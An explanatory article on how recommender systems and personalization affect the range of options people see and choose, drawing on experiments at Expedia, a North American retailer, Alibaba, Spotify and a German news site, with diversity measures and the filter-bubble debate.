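# How personalization and recommender systems narrow the options users see

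## What it means for a system to narrow someone's options

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large collection to show a particular person. The Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage, Spotify's home screen and the "customers also bought" row in an online shop are all recommenders. Search engines and AI assistants do similar work but start from a request. Personalization means that the selection differs from person to person, usually because it draws on what each has clicked, bought or watched. Amazon put the first large and widely known recommender online in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Social networks adopted the method only in the 2010s.

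Nobody can look through a million products, so some selection has to happen, but people disagree about its effect. Critics say that people who rely on recommenders end up with a smaller or more repetitive range of things to read, hear and buy. Defenders say the same systems lead people to things they would never have found otherwise. Both can be right about the same system, because "narrow" covers several different changes, and researchers have often measured different ones.

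A system's catalogue is everything it could show. Exposure is what a user sees, weighted where possible by the attention each position gets. Choice architecture is the broader term for selecting, ordering and presenting options in ways that affect what people choose.

### From the catalogue to a choice

A newly listed rucksack in a large online shop has to pass through a series of filters before anyone can buy it, and any of them can remove it. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual sequence from company blog posts, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents.

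The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, typically for all users. The later stages vary by user.

The next stage, retrieval or candidate generation, removes by far the most items. On a feed built around accounts the user follows, the candidates are mostly the posts those accounts have published since the last visit. Elsewhere, a small, fast model roughly predicts what might interest the user. Thorburn and colleagues estimate that about 500 items remain out of potentially millions. The largest systems now remove an even greater share. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a paper by ByteDance's e-commerce engineers, describes retrieval as selecting thousands of candidates from a catalogue of around a billion, or a few in every million. A second stage reduces these to hundreds, and a third puts them in their final order, all within a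 few hundred milliseconds. If retrieval leaves out the rucksack, the most accurate model in the pipeline never scores it, and the shopper has no sign that it exists.

Business goals, as well as a shopper's taste, affect which items a recommender selects. ByteDance's system previously used one retrieval channel for clicks and orders, and others to promote discovery or advertising. The new design combines these into a single model, which first predicts features of the coming interaction (whether the shopper will buy, at what value, and how unfamiliar the product category is) and then generates items to match. The operator can shift those predictions towards a business goal by changing one setting, without retraining the model. This could narrow what a shopper sees if the operator favours likely orders, though favouring unfamiliar categories would widen it.

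Ranking then gives each surviving candidate a score. On most platforms the core of the score is a weighted sum of predicted probabilities:

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + …

Platforms choose the weights and add other terms, such as a penalty for content that looks like low-quality news. Because this procedure scores each item separately, the top of the list can fill up with near-duplicates, such as ten posts about the same scandal. A re-ranking step corrects for that. Instagram's Explore page has applied a penalty to successive posts from the same account, and YouTube has experimented with capping how many similar videos can appear in any stretch of the list. Most pipelines thus include a step meant to add variety, and platforms decide how strongly to apply it.

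The remaining options form the slate, the list on the screen. The user makes the last two cuts, first to the options they seriously consider and then to a choice. In 1990 the marketing scholars Hauser and Wernerfelt defined the consideration set as the brands a consumer "considers seriously" before deciding. They noted that, under any of several definitions, it tends to be small relative to the number of brands on offer. For example, in the 51,510 Expedia hotel search sessions analysed in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022), users saw 26 hotels on average, opened the detail pages of 1.14, and booked a room in 8% of sessions. Clicks are only a rough measure of consideration, since a shopper can assess a hotel from the price and star rating shown in the list.

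### What position does

Items at the top of a list get more clicks. That alone is weak evidence that position causes the extra clicks, because a competent ranking puts the most suitable items at the top, and they would attract clicks anywhere. Researchers have to randomize the order of the list to separate the effect of position from the effect of suitability.

Between November 2012 and June 2013, Expedia showed some customers its normal hotel ranking and others the same kind of list in random order. It later released the data for a data science competition. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) used 166,036 of these searches, about a third of them with shuffled results. In the shuffled lists, a hotel's position was unrelated to its quality, yet hotels nearer the top still drew more clicks. Each step down the page lowered a hotel's chance of a click by about 0.19 percentage points. Hotels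 in the first five places were about six percentage points more likely to get a click than those from the twenty-first place on, a large gap given that the average hotel on the list gets a click about 4% of the time.

Once a shopper had opened a hotel's page, the chance of a booking was the same wherever the hotel had appeared in the results, so position apparently affected only which hotels shoppers looked at. Under Expedia's normal ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top were more likely to be opened and more likely to be booked once opened. An analyst with only the ordinary logs would therefore have overestimated the effect of position, by attributing to it results that were due to good matching between hotels and shoppers.

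Using the same experiment, Greminger calculates that moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top adds 1.82 percentage points to an average click rate of 4.39%, and raises its chance of being booked by about 38% of the average booking rate. The gain is larger for cheap hotels and for those with generally appealing features. The effect of one place on the list on clicks is more than 60% smaller for hotels at the expensive end of the price range than for those at the cheap end, so moving a cheap hotel down the list changes more choices than moving an expensive one down.

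There is less agreement about why position matters. Expedia reserved certain slots for ads offering discounts at unnamed hotels, which pushed the hotels below them down one place without changing their order. The demoted hotels lost clicks. Ursu concludes that people click less further down because looking further takes effort, not because they expect worse hotels there. In Greminger's model, shoppers see only the first few hotels, then decide repeatedly whether to scroll. Someone who stops at the twelfth hotel therefore doesn't have the twentieth as an option at all, whereas in Ursu's account it is still an option but takes more effort to consider. Greminger reports that the scrolling model fits the pattern of bookings better, but the data do not record how far anyone scrolled, so the evidence for it is indirect.

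The Expedia data include only searches with at least one click, and Expedia deliberately oversampled searches that ended in a booking. Comparisons between positions still hold, but the absolute rates of clicking and booking do not apply to everyone who used the site. There is also no reason to expect the same figures in a video feed, where users can try the next item with one movement of the thumb.

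### How a recommender learns from clicks and purchases

The predictions in the pipeline come from records of past behaviour. The oldest widely used method, collaborative filtering, uses only these records and needs no information about the products themselves. If many buyers of a tent also bought a certain stove, the shop shows the stove to the next person who looks at the tent. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for better predictions. The leading entries relied on matrix factorization, which describes every film and every user by a list of numbers, chosen so that combining a film's list with a user's list roughly reproduces the known ratings. The same lists are also used to predict ratings for films the user has never come across. Many current systems represent users and items as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions,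 where a user and an item that are close together are a likely match. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, most of these methods estimate how people similar to this user responded to items similar to this one.

The rucksack has no buyers yet, so the system can use only its description and photographs, while an older model has data from ten thousand sales. This difference leads to popularity bias, the tendency to favour items that are already popular because there is more data on them.

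The records have a second defect, which *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a 2020 survey of the field, calls exposure bias. A purchase is a fairly good sign that someone wanted the item, but the lack of one is ambiguous, because the person may have disliked the item or never seen it. Responses also depend on position, because people pay more attention near the top. If someone responds to the first, third and sixth posts in a feed of ten, the pattern partly reflects interest and partly reflects position. A system that treated every lack of response as a refusal would push unseen items further down, and would then collect even less evidence in their favour.

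Designers can break this cycle through exploration, which means showing some items the system has little data on. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports a live experiment that split both the users and the items of a platform into two groups. In the first group, the usual system filled every slot with its best predictions. In the second, the platform reserved some slots for new items and items with few positive interactions so far. After three months, more items in the second group had built up an audience, at every audience size the researchers measured. Some items had therefore been shown too rarely because the system lacked data on them, not because nobody liked them.

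### Counting options

A recommender can increase the variety of items each user sees while reducing the variety across all users. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* with a platform that has four users and four items, A, B, C and D. At first each user picks a different item. After the platform adds a recommender, all four users pick both A and B. Each user now has two items instead of one, but the group as a whole has gone from four items to two.

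Individual diversity is the variety in what one user sees or consumes, while aggregate diversity is the spread of consumption over the catalogue across all users. The two can move in opposite directions. In a podcast experiment that Holtz and colleagues ran at Spotify, personalization went with less variety per listener and more across the audience. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 articles, adds a third level, item diversity, which is the variety of people who consume an item. For example, a folk album that reaches only folk fans may sell as well as one that reaches all kinds of listeners, but its item diversity is much lower.

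Putting numbers on any of these starts with shares. Let pᵢ be the share of exposure, or of purchases, that goes to option i out of n, with the shares adding up to 1. Four measures are common:

- Shannon entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where an option with a share of zero adds nothing.
- The effective number of options: exp(H).
- The Herfindahl-Hirschman index: HHI = Σ pᵢ².
- The Gini coefficient: G = (2/n) Σ i·pᵢ − (n + 1)/n, with the options numbered from the smallest share to the largest.

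With three options at shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03. Its exponential is easier to interpret. Here exp(1.03) is about 2.8, so the spread is as wide as it would be with 2.8 equally prominent options. Three equal shares would give exactly 3. The HHI is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, which is the chance that two random draws from the distribution land on the same option. Unlike entropy, the HHI rises as concentration increases, reaching 1 when one option has the entire share, and it gives more weight to the largest shares.

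The effective number can also account for position. If the attention each product gets in a list of ten is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the second gets half as much as the first and the tenth gets a tenth as much, the effective number of options is about 7.3 rather than ten.

Applied to the four-user example, the measures give these values:

| | One user, before | One user, after | All users, before | All users, after |
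|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy H | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Effective number | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| HHI | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gini (four items) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality between items, from 0 when all have equal shares towards 1 when a single item has everything, and it depends on which items are counted. For the shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is 0.2. Adding seven products that nobody buys to the same catalogue raises it to 0.76, although no purchase has changed and the other three measures stay the same. The coefficient can also stay the same when options are lost. If a shop with ten equally popular products withdraws five and the rest still sell equally, the Gini coefficient stays at zero while the effective number drops from ten to five. Pappalardo and colleagues make the related point that diversity can fall without concentration rising.

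None of these formulas accounts for how much the options differ. Someone who listens to thirty true-crime podcasts equally often has an effective number of thirty if the options are podcasts, and of one if they are categories. Holtz and colleagues counted categories, of which Spotify had thirteen at the time. Entropy also depends on how much someone listens. A person who plays a single podcast all month has an entropy of zero, which reflects how little they listened as much as how narrow their taste is.

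### The filter-bubble thesis and its critics

The best-known claim about narrowing comes from the activist Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Pariser argued that personalization creates "a unique universe of information" for each person, which fundamentally changes how people come across ideas. He called the filters "a kind of invisible autopropaganda, indoctrinating us with our own ideas", and warned that they leave less room for chance encounters that teach people something. He also predicted that they would strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what fits one's existing views, and that stories about sex, power and gossip would get through most easily. He described the mechanism as a "you loop", in which people click on what they like, the system shows them more of it, and their next clicks come from that narrower selection.

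One objection is that people narrow their own options. Communication researchers call this selective exposure, and it is much older than the internet. Readers pick newspapers that agree with them, and friends pass on articles they like. Holtz and colleagues cite studies from 2006 and 2015 that attribute politically one-sided reading more to users' own choices than to algorithms. If so, a one-sided reading history does not show that a recommender had any effect. Only a comparison that changes the system while keeping the person the same can separate the two causes.

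The objection has a weakness, though. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) reviews the evidence and finds that selective exposure is usually weak on average. People seek out agreeable information more than they avoid disagreeable information, and strong partisans often read the other side. In one study it cites, visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to visit the *New York Times* in the same month, though this doesn't show what they read there or how they took it. If people's own habits narrow their reading only a little, those habits can't explain much narrowing, with or without an algorithm. Self-selection and the recommender also affect each other, since the system learns from clicks and users click on what it shows them, so it may not always be possible, even in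 principle, to determine how much each contributes.

Critics also ask what the filter bubble is being compared with. A person without a personalized feed may read one local paper, watch one channel and talk to colleagues with similar jobs. Stray and colleagues point out that feedback loops also run through cable television and newspapers, though more slowly, as editors adjust their coverage to chase ratings. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. At that rate, users of a purely chronological feed would also miss 70% of the posts, those published while they were asleep or at work. Measuring a personalized feed on its own therefore cannot show that personalization narrowed it, however narrow it looks, though this objection does not show that recommenders widen anything either.

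Researchers disagree partly because they use "filter bubble" to mean different things. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) analysed 40 empirical studies and found that the term covered three different phenomena. Some researchers study the system's output, for example by measuring the range of topics and political positions that two news sites recommend. Others study behaviour, meaning what people click and consume. A third group studies whether people's tastes or opinions harden over time. Their findings may differ because a user whose feed becomes more uniform may still read widely elsewhere. People can also settle into a routine even when their feed is varied. Albert and colleagues add that, in most of the studies, researchers vary the algorithm and give much less attention to the interface, the available content or the people who run the platform,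 all of which also shape what users encounter.

Stray and colleagues would go further and drop the term. They propose measuring what people engage with, what they see and what they think, and testing each causal link from one to the next. In 2023 they judged that every link probably exists in some form, often with small effects, but that nobody had yet measured the whole loop consistently among real users. They also argue that narrowed exposure matters only if it changes what people think. That standard is reasonable for political opinion but too strict for options, because a traveller who never sees a cheaper hotel has lost an option even if their beliefs don't change.

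### Narrower in what, for whom, and against which baseline

These three questions apply to every case, whether it concerns a shop, a feed or an assistant.

Narrowing can be measured in different units (products, categories, sources, political positions) and at different stages. Ursu's result shows that an influence can be strong at one stage and absent at the next, so a finding about exposure does not establish an effect on consideration sets or purchases. Some researchers measure reachability instead of exposure or consumption, meaning whether a user could get a given item recommended by behaving differently.

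The question "for whom" matters because variety for a single user and variety across the whole audience can move in opposite directions, as the four-user example shows. Effects may also differ between average and unusual users. Stray and colleagues suggest that recommenders may have small effects on most people and much larger ones on a few, which averages would hide. Sellers and creators can also lose their customers when aggregate diversity drops, even while each customer gets more variety than before.

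The choice of baseline, the alternative a system is compared with, can reverse the conclusion about whether it narrows options. The baseline might be no recommendations, a bestseller list, a chronological feed, or an earlier version of the algorithm. In the example of the four users, a recommender might lead two of them to take A and B and the other two to take C and D. Compared with the original situation, in which each user found one item on their own, each user's variety has doubled and the total variety across users is unchanged. If the shop would otherwise have promoted A and B to everyone as bestsellers, each user's variety is unchanged and the total has doubled. If the users would otherwise have browsed the full list and taken some of all four items, the recommender has halved each user's variety.

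## Online shops: recommendations compared with none, and with personal data removed

Online shops generate the "customers who bought this also bought" row of products by applying collaborative filtering to their past orders. A common variant, "customers who viewed this also viewed", uses page views instead.

In the 2000s many people expected these panels to spread sales across more products. Online shops could offer far more titles than physical shops, and the writer Chris Anderson argued in *The Long Tail* that recommenders would lead people from familiar hits to niche products they didn't know. Others suspected that popularity bias would concentrate sales even more.

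### The popularity feedback loop

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) turned that suspicion into a mathematical model. Customers with similar tastes arrive one after another, and each buys one of two products, white or black. Without recommendations, each would buy white with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more to the group so far, tossing a coin if sales are tied, and each customer follows the recommendation with probability r. Each purchase adds to the sales totals that determine the next recommendation.

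While white is ahead, its expected share of new sales is:

share = p(1 − r) + r

The first term covers customers who ignore the recommendation and choose white anyway. The second covers those who follow it.

Suppose customers like the two products equally (p = 0.5) and 30% follow the recommendation (r = 0.3). Out of every 100 customers, 30 buy the leader because the shop recommends it, and the other 70 split evenly, 35 to each product. The leader gets 65% of sales, although without the recommendation each product would get half. Eventually one product takes a permanent lead, and chance in the early sales determines which one.

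A product's early lead can outweigh customers' preference for its rival. If 70% of customers would choose white unprompted and half follow recommendations, white ends up with 85% of sales about 73% of the time. In the remaining cases, black gets ahead early and ends up with 65% of sales. The feedback loop occasionally makes sales more even, when a slightly less popular product happens to get ahead early and ends up with a narrow majority. For most combinations of these two percentages, though, the loop makes sales more concentrated on average.

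Real shops have many products and customers with different tastes, so Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated a market of 50 customers and 50 products, using actual recommender algorithms. Each customer started with knowledge of most of the mainstream products and a few close to their own taste. A recommendation made the customer permanently aware of a product and briefly made it more prominent. The basic algorithm recommended the most popular product among similar customers. A second version lowered the scores of products that were popular with everyone. People in the industry had told the researchers that this was common practice.

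Both algorithms concentrated sales. The Gini coefficient, which is higher when sales are less equal across products, rose from 0.72 to 0.81 with the basic algorithm and to 0.74 with the second. With the second algorithm, the average customer bought 1.83 different products, up from 1.67. Customers were discovering products that were new to them but that other people were already buying.

The result depended on how the simulated customers responded. When recommendations only made them aware of a product, without making it more prominent, the second algorithm spread sales slightly more widely. A simulation can't show which response is closer to how real shoppers behave.

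### Switching recommendations on

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a randomized experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. It ran for two weeks in August 2013 and covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products, from groceries to jewellery. The retailer showed 137,167 of the users an "also purchased" panel on product pages and 124,770 an "also viewed" panel. The other 876,301 saw no panel. The panels usually held six products, based on the product on the page and anything the user had viewed or bought before.

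Sales were more concentrated with either panel than with none, and the purchase-based panel had the larger effect. In the group shown that panel, the best-selling subcategory (a narrow grouping such as speakers or desktop computers) accounted for 5.6% of purchases and the top five for 14.5%, compared with 2.2% and 10.0% in the group without recommendations. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.68 to 0.80 in home and pet products and from 0.71 to 0.81 in toys, but did not change in clothing. Across the retailer's sixteen departments, the increase was statistically significant in seven when Lee and Hosanagar counted sales by subcategory, and in all sixteen when they counted individual products.

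Group size could have distorted this comparison. A small group of buyers leaves more products unsold by chance alone, which looks like concentration. Lee and Hosanagar therefore repeated the analysis with equal-sized random samples from each group, and the result held.

They found no consistent change in individual diversity. With the purchase-based panel, grocery buyers chose from a slightly wider range of subcategories, while toy buyers chose from a slightly narrower one. But the experiment was not well suited to detecting such changes, because only 16,774 of the visitors bought anything and most of those bought a single item.

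Some evidence suggests that customers shown recommendations explored more, but in the same directions as one another. Customers of the best-selling subcategory also bought from 43 other subcategories without recommendations and from 61 with the purchase-based panel. The leading subcategories still gained market share, because the panel directed similar customers to similar products. Film buyers, for example, bought a wider mix of genres, but the top genre's share of sales was 11 percentage points higher than in the control group.

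Lee and Hosanagar also report that niche products sold more than they would have without recommendations, even though their market share fell. This is possible because total sales grew. Buyers who saw the purchase-based panel bought 5% more items on average. If a shop's total sales rise from 1,000 to 1,050 and its sales of niche products rise from 200 to 202, the niche share falls from 20% to 19.2%. This helps a small producer who needs volume to cover fixed costs but hurts one who depends on being as well known as the competition.

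The gain in niche sales is less certain than the loss of share. In Lee and Hosanagar's figures, the subcategories outside the best-selling quarter fell from 18.5% of purchases to 16.0% with the purchase-based panel. Even with a 5% rise in total purchases, those subcategories would have about 9% fewer sales. The evidence for a gain comes from a separate calculation that adjusts for group size differently, which may explain the conflict.

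The experiment probably captured only the beginning of the feedback loop. The retailer updated the recommender every three days, so two weeks allowed only a few rounds. More than three-quarters of visitors saw no recommendations. If the updates used data from the whole site, as the original training did, they relied mostly on sales to people the recommendations had not influenced. The effect could grow if every visitor saw recommendations for a year. It could also shrink. Lee and Hosanagar acknowledge that shoppers may respond most enthusiastically when recommendations are new.

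### Removing personal data at Alibaba

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 555,800 customers of Alibaba, China's largest online retailer, designed to simulate a strict privacy law. Half of them saw the usual personalized recommendations on the home page. For the other half, the home-page algorithm could no longer use demographic details or past browsing, clicks and purchases, though it still had data on products and merchants.

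*How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, says the experiment ran on an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, on a platform with two billion product listings. Without personal data, the algorithm could only recommend generally popular products. The 1,000 most-displayed products then accounted for almost 90% of all product views on the home page.

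CKGSB (2024), the Beijing business school where Sun is a professor, published the main effect sizes:

| Home-page outcome | Change when personal data was removed |
|---|---|
| Number of different products recommended | From 4 million to about 280,000 |
| Product views | −33.6% |
| Click-through rate | −75.3% |
| Number of transactions | −86% |
| Sales value | −81.1% |
| Sales value, small and medium-sized sellers | −90% |
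| Sales value, leading sellers | −79% |

Smaller merchants lost the most. Their product views fell by 54%, compared with 27% for leading sellers, and their home-page sales fell by about 90%, compared with 79%. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a university summary of the research, describes large merchants as not significantly affected. That is hard to reconcile with their fall in sales, although their position relative to smaller sellers did improve. Among customers, browsing and purchases fell most for women, newer users and people in smaller cities and towns.

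The 81% figure applies only to sales through the home-page recommendations, although the abstract of Harvard Business Review's *What If All Personal-Data Use Were Banned?* (2024) gives it as the decline in purchases. Customers used the search bar more, and Yuan and colleagues found that extra purchases through search offset 52.8% of the lost sales value. People already spent several times as much through search as through the home page, so total spending across the two fell by only about 5%, on a rough calculation from the paper's figures.

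Search replaced some options better than others. Home-page views of clothing fell by 91%, and views of clothing in search results rose by 9%. When home-page views of a category fell, customers viewed more of it in search only if it was the category they had been clicking on most, and they typed longer, more specific queries. Home-page views of furniture and groceries more than quadrupled, and customers then viewed 26% more of these products in search. This included customers who had shown little interest in them before, who apparently got the idea from the home page. Search therefore helps people who already know what they want much more than people who would like a product but never think to look for it.

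The experiment probably overstates the harm a privacy law would do. Alibaba removed the data for a day and left the rest of the page unchanged. Under a permanent ban, a shop could redesign its home page, for instance by asking visitors what they were looking for. Three of the five authors worked at Alibaba, which has a commercial interest in how governments regulate personal data. That is a reason to be cautious about the policy conclusions, but not to doubt such large differences between randomly assigned groups.

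### Why the two results are compatible

Personalized recommendations concentrated sales at the North American retailer, where the control group saw no recommendations. Removing personalization concentrated recommendations at Alibaba, where customers without it still saw a full page of recommendations, mostly of bestsellers. These results are compatible because the baselines differ.

A personalized recommender can fall between these two baselines. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation produced this order eight years before the retailer's results appeared:

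| Simulated shop | Gini coefficient of sales |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 |
| Collaborative filter that marks down popular products | 0.74 |
| Basic collaborative filter | 0.81 |
| List of the five bestsellers | 0.85 |

Without recommendations, customers choose among the products they already know, which differ from person to person. A collaborative filter recommends products that are popular among similar customers, so campers converge on one stove and cooks on one pan. A bestseller list steers both groups towards the same five products.

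Neither experiment included all three conditions, so the ranking of all three within a single shop comes from the simulation. The experiments also measured different things. Lee and Hosanagar measured concentration in what people viewed and bought, while the clearest Alibaba figures are for what the home page displayed.

Removing personal data would probably have a much smaller effect on a product page's "also bought" panel than it had on Alibaba's home page. The product being viewed is a clue to what else the visitor wants, even if the shop knows nothing about them. Someone looking at a tent, for example, may need a stove. The retailer's panels relied on this clue for first-time visitors. A home page offers no such clue, so Alibaba's algorithm had little besides popularity on which to base its recommendations.

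Banning personalization and removing recommendations could therefore have opposite effects on small sellers. A shop that stops using personal data but keeps its recommendation slots may fill them with bestsellers. If it removes the slots, customers have to search and browse, and in the retailer's experiment sales were then more evenly spread.

### Whether shoppers were better off

Both experiments mainly measured views, clicks and purchases, which do not show whether people ended up with products that suited them better. The 5% rise in items per buyer at the retailer could mean that recommendations helped people find useful things or that recommendations encouraged impulse buying.

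Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation shows that higher sales don't prove that recommendations help customers find products that suit them. When recommendations mainly told customers about products they hadn't known, customers bought things closer to their tastes and the shop sold more. When recommendations made products much more prominent, sales rose even more, but customers bought things further from their tastes because they took what was in front of them instead of a better match elsewhere on the site. Those customers may still be no worse off if they value the time saved.

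In the Alibaba results, customers clicked on 4.5% of the personalized recommendations they saw and 1.1% of the unpersonalized ones. This is good evidence that they found the personalized ones more relevant, but weaker evidence that they were happier with what they bought.

Concentration is not necessarily bad for shoppers either. A product may sell widely because it is good, and a popular film gives people something to talk about with their friends. But shoppers lose out when they would have preferred an obscure product and never came across it, and sales records don't show that loss.

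## Spotify and Netflix: variety for one listener and variety across an audience

Most buyers in the North American retailer's experiment bought a single item, so there was little individual variety to measure. Streaming subscribers leave a much longer record because they pay a flat fee, with no extra charge for another programme, and many come back daily. Researchers can therefore measure variety in one person's choices as well as across the whole audience.

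### Podcasts on Spotify

From 18 April to 2 May 2019, Spotify ran an experiment on 852,937 paying users in seventeen countries, none of whom had ever played or followed a podcast on the service. Each saw a shelf of ten shows, headed "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the app's home screen. For 405,401 users, a neural network chose the shows from their music listening and demographic details. The other 447,536 saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. Spotify fixed both sets of recommendations in advance and hid the shelf once someone had played or followed a podcast. The results therefore show the effect of one set of suggestions, without the popularity feedback loop.

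Holtz and colleagues report that personalization raised the number of users who played at least one podcast by 36.33% and plays per user by 28.90%. Plays rose from a low base, from about eight per hundred users with the popular shelf to about ten with the personalized one.

Among the people who listened, the entropy of their listening across podcast categories was 11.51% lower with the personalized shelf. They also had less in common with one another. To measure this, Holtz and colleagues described each listener by the share of their plays in each category, and compared that profile with the average for the group:

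ID = (1/n) Σ [1 − cos(Γⱼ, Γ̄)]²

Here n is the number of listeners, Γⱼ is the profile of listener j, and Γ̄ is the average profile. The cosine is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions and 0 when they have no category in common, so ID rises as listeners' profiles diverge from the average. ID was 5.96% higher with the personalized shelf.

Listeners can differ in the categories they play and still concentrate on a few shows, so differences between listeners are not quite the same as aggregate diversity. But plays also became more evenly spread across individual podcasts, with the Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most popular falling from 0.692 to 0.642, according to Holtz and colleagues.

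Both changes make sense because the control group saw popularity lists. Such a list recommends the same ten shows to all Danish women in their late twenties, and those shows may cover comedy, news and crime. Personalized recommendations give a jazz fan and a metal fan among those women different shows, but each fan's ten shows may be more similar to one another.

The retailer's experiment had the opposite result, with more concentrated sales and no consistent change in variety for individuals. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the algorithm, the setting and the choice of measure could all explain the difference. They counted categories, while earlier researchers had mostly counted products. The measure can't be the whole explanation, though, because their own count by podcast also shows less concentration. The baseline is a more likely reason, since the retailer's control group saw no recommendations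 and Spotify's saw a list of popular podcasts.

### Who counts as a listener

The 11.51% figure compares people who played a podcast in one group with those who did in the other. Spotify assigned the shelves at random, but users chose whether to listen, and the personalized shelf brought in people who would otherwise have played nothing.

This can mislead. Suppose 90 people in each group would have listened anyway, with an average entropy of 0.6, and another 30 try one show in one category because of the personalized shelf. Those 30 have an entropy of zero, so the average among listeners is 0.45 in the personalized group and 0.6 in the other, although nobody's listening has narrowed.

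Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened whichever shelf they saw. They assumed that personalization discouraged nobody from listening, so every listener in the control group was of this type. The listeners in the personalized group also included people who listened only because of the personalization. The researchers used each of these listeners' age, gender and account age to estimate the chance that the person would have listened anyway, and weighted the comparison accordingly.

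| Users compared | Difference in average entropy with the personalized shelf |
|---|---|
| Everyone who played a podcast | −11.51% |
| People who would have listened with either shelf (estimated) | −11.29% |
| All users, counting non-listeners as zero | +21.16% |

The estimate in the middle row is the best evidence that personalization narrowed anyone's listening, but it depends on the strong assumption that, among people of the same age, gender and account age, those who needed persuading to try a podcast have listening habits as varied as those of people who would have tried one anyway. The people who needed no persuading are probably keener listeners. If keener listeners also have more varied habits, the method overstates the narrowing.

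The change was also small in absolute terms. Entropy fell by 0.07, which would take a typical listener from about 1.9 effective categories to about 1.7. Some of that fall could come from the way podcasters label their shows. Spotify's data split each play evenly across a show's category tags, so one play of a show with four tags has the same entropy as one play in each of four categories. If the personalized shelf favoured shows with fewer tags, entropy would fall even if people listened just as widely. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much this contributed.

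The bottom row has the opposite sign because people who play nothing have an entropy of zero, and personalization led some of them to start listening. A person who had never tried a podcast gains variety by going from no categories to one.

Most of the narrowing was on the home screen, where listeners' entropy was 17.70% lower, compared with 3.31% lower in other parts of the app, such as search. The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the experiment ended, so two weeks of personalized suggestions do not seem to have changed people's habits for long. The later data are of little use for judging this, however, because Spotify gave everyone the personalized shelf in late May.

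### One slot on a news homepage

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) provides evidence over a longer period, from an experiment that ran from December 2017 to May 2018 on a German news site with over 20 million visitors a month. Editors chose and ordered about 80 articles for the homepage. In half of the conditions, an algorithm could replace the fourth article with another of the 80, choosing from the topic the reader seemed most likely to click on. The site randomly assigned a condition at each visit, so the same person could see the editors' order in the morning and the personalized one in the afternoon. This let the researchers compare the same reader's behavior with and without personalization.

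Clicks on the fourth slot rose by about 4% in that comparison. The algorithm did worse than the editors on days with surprising news and for readers with three or fewer previous visits, about whom it knew little. For readers with about 50 previous visits, it raised clicks by 18.5%.

Personalization also reduced the variety of topics each reader clicked on. The reduction appeared after a delay, grew as people returned, and was larger for those who had read narrowly before the experiment. This pattern is close to Pariser's "you loop", and it is stronger evidence of such a loop than the podcast experiment could provide, because the news algorithm kept learning from its readers for months.

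Yet the algorithm removed nothing from the page, so the narrowing came entirely from a change in position. It could promote only articles the editors had already chosen, the rest kept their relative order, and the fourth slot drew only about 3% of the site's clicks. Readers alternated between the two versions, so the experiment didn't measure how far their reading would have narrowed if they had seen only the personalized one. It also didn't test what would happen if the algorithm arranged the whole page. A narrower range of topics doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of opinions either, since a reader who clicks only on politics may still read commentators from several parties.

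### What listeners choose for themselves

Music listeners can also search, build a library or make their own playlists. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) compared listening that people directed themselves with listening that Spotify programmed for them. It used the July 2019 listening histories of more than 100 million users and concentrated on paying subscribers because free accounts restrict what people can play.

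Unlike entropy, their measure accounts for how much songs differ. An algorithm trained on more than 850 million playlists places each song in a 40-dimensional space, close to songs that often appear on the same playlists. Two Beatles songs have a high similarity, while a funk track and a Gregorian chant have a low one. A listener's score is the average similarity between the songs they play and the centre of their listening.

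The vast majority of users listened to more varied music when they found it themselves than when Spotify programmed it. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 tended to play more from their own collections and less from programmed sources.

These patterns do not show that recommendations narrow anyone's taste. Anderson and colleagues point out that people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something different. For example, a person who puts on a jazz station while cooking has chosen to hear similar songs. The programmed category also included music charts and playlists compiled by Spotify's editors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalization.

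Among Spotify users who played similar amounts of music, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year, and free users with varied tastes were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. This doesn't show that variety causes loyalty, because enthusiasm for music could produce both. If variety does cause loyalty, a recommender that narrows listening to increase plays today could lose the company subscribers later.

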